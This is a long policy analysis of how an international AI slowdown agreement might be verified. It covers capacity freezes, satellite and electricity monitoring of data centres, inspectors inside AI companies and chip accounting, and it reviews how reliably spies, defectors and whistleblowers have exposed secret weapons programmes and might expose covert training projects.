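Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposes a cruder limit in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would agree how many gigawatts of data centres each could add. They would declare their largest sites, keep accounts of processors and memory, and let inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice. Other countries could join and might get permission to build more to serve their own populations. Wenger argues that AI systems that improve themselves would need huge extra capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay them considerably.

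A ban on new data center construction would be easy to check from space. Epoch AI uses satellite images to follow construction from land clearing to finished roof. But the ban would take effect slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so buildings already under way could keep adding capacity for most of the preparation period. A ban on installing more chips would take effect sooner. It would also stop owners from replacing old chips with newer ones that do more calculations per watt, which a limit in gigawatts would allow.

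Scher and colleagues cite two estimates that suggest what a freeze could achieve. The computation used for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three a year. Together these amount to a 12- to 15-fold improvement each year. Without new chips, the improvement would fall towards threefold, although developers could offset some of the loss for a while by giving their biggest runs a larger share of their existing chips.

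A freeze would therefore slow the growth of AI considerably, but it would not enforce a cap on training, because existing fleets are already thousands of times larger than needed to exceed the cap. Wenger expects share prices to fall but thinks companies would gain overall, since their customers are years away from making full use of current models. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a company that had planned to overtake its rivals with a new data centre would disagree.

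### Satellites and electricity meters

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres by a combination of three features: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. It estimates the power of the computers from the cooling:

computing power in watts = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has made larger mistakes. Its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 gigawatts, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

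On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. That is impressive for a private group using commercial images, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local authorities publish permits, so the figure reflects how well outsiders can study data centres that nobody is hiding.

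Small sites are harder to find because they look like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs disappear as a site shrinks, and Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly each size of cluster could reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large building and power lines | 3 hours |
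| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |

The times assume chips running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as the 16-bit kind.

An image classifier built by Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four sites are too few to determine the detection limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

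Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night, but at 10 megawatts it could still be mistaken for a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. At a tenth of a megawatt, it is one of millions of ordinary business customers. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters. Inspectors would need electricity companies' records to identify these sites, whereas satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues point out that the energy used by a known site also gives a rough estimate of how much computing it has done.

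All of this is less reliable if a state deliberately hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether undersea data centres could be detected, or established whether they could be large enough to train leading models. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends them as one method among several.

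Secret data centres are also harder to find because low-communication training lets a state spread the work across several sites instead of using one conspicuous building. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for the data centres.

The blind spot matters less for larger forbidden runs. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the cap of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. At the same speed per chip, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take that site more than three years, and a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents almost four months. Monitoring from above is therefore much better at preventing the largest secret runs than at enforcing the cap.

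### Inspectors inside the companies

None of the measures so far reveals what researchers are working on. The most ambitious proposal for finding out is "whole-lab inspection", from *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything.

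Companies already collect much of the necessary information for their own purposes. Most record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers, and they keep logs of experiments and of the jobs staff submit to the computers. An inspector could sort these jobs by computing power, read the code of the largest and ask the team what the job was for. AI systems could search the rest of the records for anything suspicious.

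The inspectors could also add up the chip-hours used by all the logged jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours available. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. If the logged jobs account for only 70 per cent of the available chip-hours, the company would have to show that the chips were idle for the rest.

The great attraction of this approach is that inspectors could enforce many kinds of rules, including rules on reinforcement learning and other training of existing models, which bandwidth limits barely restrict. AI Frontiers suggests that they could measure how much a model had improved after such training and block its release if the gain was too large. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or how much computing power a company spends on AI that does its own research. Training for safety or for narrow purposes such as medicine could continue.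 According to AI Frontiers, joint inspection alone could delay AI development for many years, giving engineers time to build better devices.

It concludes that a slowdown needs no new technology, only political will. This is literally true, since governments could hire inspectors and companies could give them accounts tomorrow, but the inspectors might not be able to trust what they read. The logs come from the company under inspection, and a government determined to cheat could order it to falsify them. Inspectors on site would make this riskier, because the false records would have to agree with the seals, the electricity meters and what hundreds of employees say. That is a serious obstacle to a large forbidden run, but probably a smaller one to a few researchers who keep their work off the company's systems.

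The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because no precedent cited in this debate let a rival's officials permanently observe a company's research. AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but these visits were short and limited in scope. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty allowed 18 a year, for tasks such as confirming the number of warheads on a missile. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors stationed at a factory could weigh the vehicles that left it and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory. The United States does keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but they work for its own government.

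### Would rivals agree, and would it be enough?

A government might refuse full access because it would expose its companies' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets are already leaking. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce employees, break into networks or tamper with hardware, so a country that tried to race ahead would lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

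This argument has some merit, but a thief usually gets only part of what he wants and risks exposure, while the victim can repair the weakness. An inspector would see nearly everything, legally and as it happened. The country in the lead would give away the most, so it would have the strongest reason to refuse. The argument also becomes weaker as security improves, and *Plan A* would require data centres to be very secure against cyberattack. The parties could reduce the damage by letting inspectors read files only on company premises and denying them access to model weights. Training methods would be of limited use to a rival while both sides kept to the agreement, but they would be valuable if it broke down.

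In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one critic expected security agencies to resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology, and pointed out that classified sites would be closed to inspectors. A defender answered that other states could treat a refusal as grounds for coercion, as they have with nuclear enrichment plants. Such threats might not work, and a state that relied on them would be relying on deterrence rather than inspection.

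Classified sites are a problem for the other proposals too. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities admit fewer foreigners and use more automated checks, but most of those checks would not exist during the preparation period. For a military data centre, the realistic choices are to switch off the AI chips, restrict the cables where they leave the building, or keep the site small and accept that nobody can check it.

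The other objection is that inspectors only see the companies and buildings that a state has declared. AI Frontiers answers that the chip supply can be audited. Chip factories are so few and so hard to hide that the two governments could compare production and sales with declared compute, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. This is a good answer for future chips, but the best public estimate of the existing stock still leaves around a million chips unexplained. A state that had secretly gathered a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days.

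But it would have great trouble hiding them. They would draw about a gigawatt, and a single site that large would be easy to spot by satellite. To keep each site below 10 megawatts, the state would need at least 100 sites, each with its own builders, suppliers and technicians. A more realistic secret project would be far smaller and slower.

### Which measures belong together?

| Measure | How soon it could start | What it detects or prevents | Main cost | What it exposes |
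|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip census and seals | Large sites at once, the smallest within two years | Missing or undeclared chips | Paperwork, and perhaps a few per cent on chip prices | Amount and location of computing power |
| Fewer sites | Small clusters over several months | Makes any unlisted cluster a violation | Transport, new space, compensation | Little beyond the census |
| Switching off | Days | All use of the chips concerned | About $5 billion a year per gigawatt, plus lost services | Almost nothing |
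| Capacity freeze | At once, but up to two years to take full effect | Growth in computing power | Lost investment and a probable fall in share prices | Construction plans |
| Satellites and electricity data | Already in use | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Low for satellites; electricity data needs local cooperation | Location and rough size of sites |
| Whole-lab inspection | As soon as companies grant access | Forbidden training and research at declared companies | Many skilled inspectors | Research methods, code and internal messages |

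For declared compute, the strongest combination starts with a census and seals, so that inspectors know which chips are present and notice if any leave. Interconnect removal and slow cables would limit the largest training runs, and inspectors inside the companies would watch for anything these measures miss. Owners would switch off any compute the inspectors could not reach.

If either government rejected whole-lab inspection, the parties could still use the other measures, none of which reveals how a company trains its models. Reinforcement learning and small-scale research would then continue largely unchecked, unless the parties also switched off a large part of the chip stock. Each government would therefore have to choose between revealing secrets and giving up computing power. Giving up computing power would be easier to justify if the preparation period were short, because the chips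 would be idle for months instead of years.

Covert compute requires different measures. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop a hidden stock from growing, and the census would put an upper limit on its present size. After consolidation, any undeclared cluster would be clear evidence of cheating. Satellites and electricity data would probably find the large sites, and a construction freeze would make new ones easier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the sites get smaller, yet the eight proposals for AI agreements they reviewed focus less on hidden chips than on the use of declared ones. A site with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents is hard to identify from outside, so the other side would depend mainly on information from the people who built it, supplied it or worked there.

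## How reliable have human sources been in exposing secret weapons programmes?

Insiders have exposed some of the largest secret weapons programmes of the past century, but usually years after the work began. Spies and defectors have also missed large programmes altogether, and before the 2003 Iraq war some described weapons that did not exist.

Reliability here means four things, and a source can do well on one and badly on the rest. The *chance of detection* is the share of secret programmes that someone reveals. *Delay* is the time between the start of the work and outsiders learning of it. The *false alarm rate* is how often sources report a programme that doesn't exist. *Usefulness as public proof* is whether a government can show the evidence to others and convince them.

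### Insiders who talked

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Including the military laboratories, the programme eventually employed roughly 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials blamed a leak, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some prominent Western scientists found plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to talk. He defected to Britain in October 1989, when Biopreparat was about 16 years old,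 and described a programme far larger than Western analysts had imagined.

Pasechnik knew mainly about the civilian side. When the British and American governments raised the matter privately, Soviet leaders denied it. In January 1991 they let a joint team visit four sites, where staff had removed or disguised the evidence. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States and explained how the network was organised. Specialists have disputed some of his later claims about genetic engineering. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

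The large workforce did surprisingly little to shorten the delay. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and the security service watched them closely.

A human source helped stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme before it produced a bomb. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the institute that did the nuclear work, reported to the CIA during the 1980s. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States, which then pressed Taiwan to close its research reactor and end the weapons work. Chang gave American officials inside knowledge about a country they had suspected for many years and had already made stop related work in the 1970s.

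Libya's enrichment programme ended similarly. Its supplier was the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Britain's Butler review (2004), an official inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, counted the penetration of that network as a success. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the network, later said publicly that he had passed information to the CIA. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Libya gave up the programme. But the network had been selling enrichment technology to Iran since the late 1980s.

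Israel's nuclear programme shows that a whistleblower can reveal what official visits miss. Israel began building the Dimona reactor around 1958, and American officials worked out its purpose in late 1960. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the United States was especially eager to understand the programme but struggled to, and American scientists who visited during the 1960s saw only what their hosts wanted them to see. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of the underground plutonium plant. Experts who studied them concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons, though most later estimates are lower. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison.

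Perhaps the best human sources on record worked for the Soviet Union. Its agents in Britain passed on plans for an atomic bomb in the autumn of 1941, before the American project had properly begun. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos. The American project employed more than 100,000 people under strict wartime secrecy, yet the Soviet Union learned of it with almost no delay. Soviet intelligence had the advantage of spying on fairly open societies, where some scientists and officials sympathised with the Soviet Union.

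### Natanz and Fordow

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Construction had started only a year or two earlier, and none of the about 50,000 centrifuges Iran planned to install there was enriching uranium yet.

The exile group credited its own sources inside Iran, but how much it discovered for itself is unclear. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, and outside analysts used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant that December. Several accounts suggest that American intelligence already knew of the site, and some suggest that Israel passed the information to the group. If Israel did, the group mainly published what a government had learned by other means.

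The delay is much longer if measured from the start of the programme instead of the plant's construction. The IAEA concluded in 2003 that Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985, so about 17 years passed before outsiders learned of the plant where it meant to use them.

Fordow, the underground plant where Iran later disconnected its cascades, was a clearer success. The American, British and French leaders revealed it on 25 September 2009, before it had begun operating. Iran had told the IAEA four days earlier that it was building a new plant, and had probably realised that others knew. The site had room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

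Iran said that construction at Fordow had begun in 2007, but satellite images showed work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Western officials said they had been watching the site for years but didn't explain how they had found it. Press accounts have credited human sources working for more than one Western intelligence service. The governments haven't confirmed this, so although Fordow is good evidence that intelligence as a whole can expose a secret site, it is only weak evidence that human sources can.

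### What human sources missed

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. Its main method used huge electromagnets called calutrons, which the United States had abandoned after the Second World War as inefficient. Thousands of people worked on the programme. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre regularly throughout the 1980s and checked the material Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in other buildings.

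Western agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb but greatly underestimated the scale of its programme. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than 20. The Americans learned about Iraq's calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, only after the war, from an Iraqi defector. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The calutron programme had stayed hidden for about nine years, and it might have stayed hidden much longer if Iraq hadn't invaded Kuwait.

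The Soviet missile deployment in Cuba moved faster. The first missiles arrived in September 1962. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies judged in an estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, that the Soviet Union would probably not deploy such weapons there. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, tried to explain why they had missed the deployment. He writes that analysts had begun work on the estimate after reports of a steep rise in Soviet arms deliveries.

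The United States had no embassy in Cuba and few agents. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, those agents mostly reported on the stability of Castro's government, its security forces and the economy. The article argues that agencies are badly placed to find a plot they don't suspect, because they have sent their people and equipment to look for other things. The Soviet Union also told only a small group about the missile deployment and avoided sensitive radio messages.

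Refugees and agents sent so many reports of missiles in Cuba that the accurate ones were hard to recognise. An internal CIA review in November 1962 counted 211 reports of missile activity there from before that year, all of them false or mistaken. The accurate reports that arrived in September 1962 looked much like these, but a few described a closed area in the west of the island closely enough to guide a U-2 spy plane. Its photographs, taken on 14 October, confirmed that the missiles were there, about five weeks after the first had arrived.

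In both cases much depended on how well the agencies handled the information they received. Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable* discusses historian Vince Houghton's argument that the United States succeeded in assessing Nazi Germany's bomb project because one general, Leslie Groves, controlled the effort, and failed to assess the Soviet project because responsibility was scattered. In 1949 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. It tested one in August 1949, and the Americans learned of the test from radioactive dust collected by an aircraft.

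### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He arrived in Germany in 1999, and German intelligence passed nearly 100 reports from him to the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 2000 and 2001. The Germans did not let American officers question him. Some CIA officers doubted him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his claims to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA withdrew the reports in 2004, and in 2011 Curveball publicly admitted that he had lied.

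The Robb-Silberman commission, which President Bush appointed, reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that they had few good human sources and had failed to check those they had. One Iraqi defector supported Curveball's story, and the October estimate included his information even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that this defector was a fabricator.

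Physical evidence also counted against Curveball's account. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at a site near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Analysts explained the wall as a temporary structure or a deception. UN inspectors who visited the site before the war found the wall.

The Butler review also found that checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of British sources and their reports. Because Britain had few agents with direct knowledge, its intelligence service had relied on long chains of informants and on people reporting outside their usual subjects.

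The statistics of false alarms help to explain why one bad source did so much damage. Let p be the chance that a secret programme exists before anyone reports it, d the chance of a report if it does exist, and f the chance of a report if it doesn't. After one report,

chance that the programme exists = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret programme exists, a 50 per cent chance that a source would report it if it did, and a 10 per cent chance that a source would report one if it didn't. One report then raises the chance that the programme exists to about 36 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to about 74 per cent. But 100 reports from Curveball were worth little more than one, since they would all be false if he was lying.

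The commission also found that analysts were reluctant to accept an absence of evidence as reassuring because they had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the programmes, fled to Jordan. His flight led Iraq to hand over a huge store of documents, which strengthened the belief that it was still hiding weapons. But Kamel had also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true.

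Saddam Hussein encouraged the mistake by being deliberately vague in order to deter Iran. This vagueness probably influenced the American assessments, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German nuclear intelligence. Iraq also cooperated poorly with inspectors, which made it harder for outsiders to see that inspections had worked.

### Losing a whole network

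Around the end of 2010, the CIA's sources in China began to disappear. The *New York Times* reported in May 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of them by the end of 2012, and had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. In 2018, *Foreign Policy* put the number of deaths at about 30.

Some American investigators suspected that a traitor had caused the losses, while others thought China had broken into the system that the CIA used to communicate with its agents. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence secrets to China, but prosecutors did not publicly connect him with the deaths. In 2023, more than ten years after the first losses, the CIA's director, William Burns, said that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network.

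A network offers less protection than the number of agents suggests if one breach can expose them all. Suppose 20 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of learning about a secret programme. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds out is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

If the other side has identified all 20, the chance is zero. A hostile service can make things worse by leaving some agents in place and feeding them false information. The agency may go on treating their silence as reassuring for months or years.

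### The cases side by side

| Programme | Began | When outsiders learned of it | Who revealed it | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, about 60,000 people | About 1973 in its expanded form | Suspected by 1979, scale known from 1989 | Pasechnik, then Alibek | Military laboratories remain closed |
| Dimona, one reactor and a plutonium plant | About 1958 | 1960, with inside details in 1986 | Western officials and scientists, then Vanunu | Size of the arsenal |
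| Iraqi enrichment before 1991, thousands of people | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector and UN inspectors | Nearly all the secret sites |
| Missiles in Cuba, about 40,000 troops | Summer 1962 | October 1962 | A spy plane guided by local reports | Number of troops and most of the warheads |
| Natanz, about 50,000 planned centrifuges | Research in 1985, construction about 2001 | 2002 | An exile group, perhaps using a state's intelligence | The group misidentified the plant |
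| Fordow, about 3,000 planned centrifuges | Between 2002 and 2007 | Publicly in 2009, earlier in secret | Western governments | How they found it |
| Iraqi weapons in 2002 | No active programme | False alarm | Curveball and others | The central claims |

The delays ranged from weeks to 17 years. They were shortest where a government was already watching a place closely and could use an aircraft or satellite to check a tip, and longest for research inside institutions with a believable civilian purpose.

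### What larger collections of estimates show

Dramatic cases are a poor guide to average performance. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who predicts victory and then loses. One battle cannot show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. But if generals put the chance of victory at 70 per cent in each of 100 battles, they should win about 70 if their estimates are sound.

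The accuracy of an intelligence estimate is harder to judge than the outcome of a battle. The CIA essay *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* points out that many estimates are never tested, as when analysts predict what would happen if a country took some step and it never does. Others are partly right. If analysts predict 500 missiles and there turn out to be 510, most people would call the estimate correct, but there is no agreed standard for how many more would make it wrong.

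The best-known systematic study of nuclear intelligence is *Misestimation*, by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount (2014). They compared American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what historians later learned. According to the abstract of an earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. Overestimates were the more common error. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery saw the missing Iraqi weapons as part of a pattern going back decades, which he thought was dangerous because it could push governments into rash decisions.

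By contrast, an article on the political science site Good Authority, based on several years of work in government archives, reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. It treated Iraq in 2003 as an exception. The results may differ partly because the studies count different things as errors. Analysts who expect a bomb too soon look alarmist, even if they also missed an important secret facility.

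*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* examined how the three countries' agencies assessed India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies habitually exaggerated nuclear capabilities only when they expected an arms race between rivals. In 1965, after China had tested its first bomb, British analysts overestimated India's capabilities and thought it could test a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so.

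Four years later, British analysts made the opposite mistake. They told ministers that they could give six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test, though India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. India tested a device underground in May 1974, and the analysts had not given six months' warning. They had understood India's options well, and wrote in December 1973 that it might develop "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes", but they did not know when it would act.

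The study also found that more information about a government's intentions did not automatically make assessments more accurate, although a country's attitude to nuclear treaties was often an essential clue. People are often the only source on intentions, but an agent can accurately report an argument among ministers without knowing who will win it.

Agencies may have improved with practice. The online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, a study of American forecasts, scores only the assessments that later events confirmed or refuted, and examines several explanations for their improvement over time. But the studies all measure how well analysts used satellites, intercepted messages, published papers and spies together, so none gives a success rate for human sources alone. Most also concern countries already under suspicion.

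### Where does the 15 per cent figure come from?

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer writes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15 per cent. Clymer charts these estimates against the true numbers but gives no source for the data, so it is unclear how the weapons, countries and years were chosen.

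For a single estimate, the error is

error = |estimated number − true number| / true number

A median error of 15 per cent means that half the estimates were off by 15 per cent or less. That is plausible for weapons that states have been counting for years. In 2010 the American government published the official size of its nuclear stockpile, 5,113 warheads. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private analyst who had never held a security clearance produced the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, which differed from the official total by only 13 warheads, or about a quarter of one per cent.

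Estimates about closed countries have larger errors. In 1993 Russia's minister of atomic energy said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed, so the Western figure was about 27 per cent too low. During the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts estimated that there were up to 10,000 Soviet troops on the island. There were about 42,000, so even the top of that estimate was 76 per cent too low.

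All these figures measure how accurately people estimated the number of weapons or troops they already knew existed. The 15 per cent figure therefore does not mean that agencies find 85 per cent of secret programmes. Nobody published an estimate of the number of Iraqi calutrons before 1991, so a chart comparing estimates with true numbers would not include the failure to discover them.

Even for counting, an estimate with a 15 per cent error is too imprecise to reveal a small diversion. If a state with 1,000 missiles moves 50 to a secret base, an estimate of the total that may be off by 150 in either direction cannot show that they are missing. Clymer also thinks it would be hard to tell whether China had moved 5 per cent of its computing power to hidden data centres.

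### Evidence that others will believe

A government may be unable to prove that a secret programme exists without revealing how it found out, and that could get an agent killed or let the other side close the leak. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes a recent example. After private analysts found fields of new Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021, US Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery. It had probably known about the silos for some time, and may have kept quiet to protect its sources.

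Reports from human sources are the hardest kind of intelligence to convince other governments with, because they usually rest on one person's word. Since Powell's speech, those governments have had good reason to ask for more evidence. Vanunu was more persuasive because he had taken photographs, and Pasechnik's account became more credible when Alibek independently confirmed much of it.

International inspectors can turn a secret tip into public evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the IAEA relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear sites. Inspectors can then ask to visit and collect their own evidence, without having to identify the original source.

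A state can refuse an inspection. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, where the IAEA sought a special inspection after receiving intelligence about the country's nuclear activities. North Korea turned down the request in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal made its position much harder to defend, though it did not prove what was in the buildings the IAEA wanted to inspect. Tips are therefore most useful when an agreement gives inspectors the right to follow them up quickly and penalises refusal.

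### The programmes nobody found

Any success rate taken from history is biased, because historians can only study programmes that somebody revealed. If D is the number of programmes discovered and U the number that remain secret,

chance of detection = D / (D + U)

Nobody knows U, the number of programmes that outsiders have missed. With 12 programmes found, the chance of detection is 80 per cent if outsiders have missed three and 50 per cent if they have missed 12. The public record would look the same in both cases.

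The average delay is also biased downwards because it leaves out programmes that are still secret. One that has stayed hidden for 30 years would raise it considerably. Some programmes also end before anyone finds them, and governments seldom have a reason to admit to them. South Korea had one in 2004, when it was preparing to meet stricter inspection rules and told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. India's chemical weapons likewise became known because a treaty required it to declare them.

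Another bias makes human sources look worse than they are. Agencies keep their best agents secret, sometimes for decades, and if a private warning persuades a government to stop, neither side may ever mention it. Failures attract public inquiries, such as the Robb-Silberman commission and the Butler review after Iraq, but no comparable commission examines the years when analysts were right. Good Authority notes that inquiries into failures reveal what went wrong but reveal little about routine competence.

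These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. States have kept programmes with thousands of workers secret, or largely secret, for 9 to 17 years, and one well-placed person has sometimes ended the secrecy within days. These cases don't allow a precise estimate of the chance that a human source will expose the next secret programme.

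## Could human sources expose a covert training project?

Human sources would have a reasonable chance of exposing a large covert training project, because hundreds of people would have to know something about it. They are much less likely to expose a small one, and nobody can reliably estimate either chance. Both depend on who knows enough to raise the alarm, whether those people can safely reach anyone outside, and how many of them a project still needs once AI does much of the research.

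### Who would know?

Published lists of contributors give a rough idea of how many researchers and engineers work on a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Chinese lists are shorter, and Scher and colleagues give 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists leave out many people who might notice a violation. The GPT-4 list, for instance, seems to exclude the Microsoft staff who provided the infrastructure.

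A covert project could probably manage with fewer technical staff than the top AI companies employ. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build such a model with a very large computing budget.

Baker and colleagues list many potential witnesses besides researchers, including builders, suppliers, maintenance and security staff, and the officials who order or coordinate the violation. Each group would see a different part of the project.

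| People | What they might notice | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The size and purpose of the training run | Whether inspectors have approved it |
| Data-centre technicians | Extra racks or reconnected cables | What the chips are computing |
| Chip and equipment suppliers | Large orders and odd delivery addresses | Who the final user is |
| Builders and power engineers | Heavy cooling and a large electricity supply | That the building will hold AI chips |
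| Security staff | Unexplained restrictions on a room or site | What happens inside |
| Officials, managers and finance staff | The order, the budget or the cover story | The technical details |

A forbidden run in a declared data centre might involve only researchers, a few managers and the technicians who run the cluster. A hidden data centre would add the people who build, supply and guard it. Avoiding one check often means involving more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, and so has to hire one of the few companies that know how. Splitting the work between many small sites, which are hard to identify by satellite, would also increase the number of accomplices.

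Most witnesses would know only some of the relevant facts. A technician may know that a hall contains 40 racks without knowing that the owner declared 30. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees check the parts of their employer's declarations that relate to their own work, so that even someone unaware of a violation could reveal it.

### Agents, defectors and whistleblowers

A recruited agent stays in the job and can answer further questions, such as where a shipment of chips went next. The intelligence agency can also test the agent's reports against other evidence over time. But recruitment is slow, and an agency that starts only when governments sign an agreement may have nobody in the right place during a preparation period of one or two years. Agencies will also hesitate to share an agent's reports with others.

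Defectors can speak openly, hand over documents and submit to weeks of questioning, which makes them more useful for convincing other governments. But they can't report on what happens after they leave, and their disappearance warns the people running the project. They may also exaggerate to seem more valuable to their hosts.

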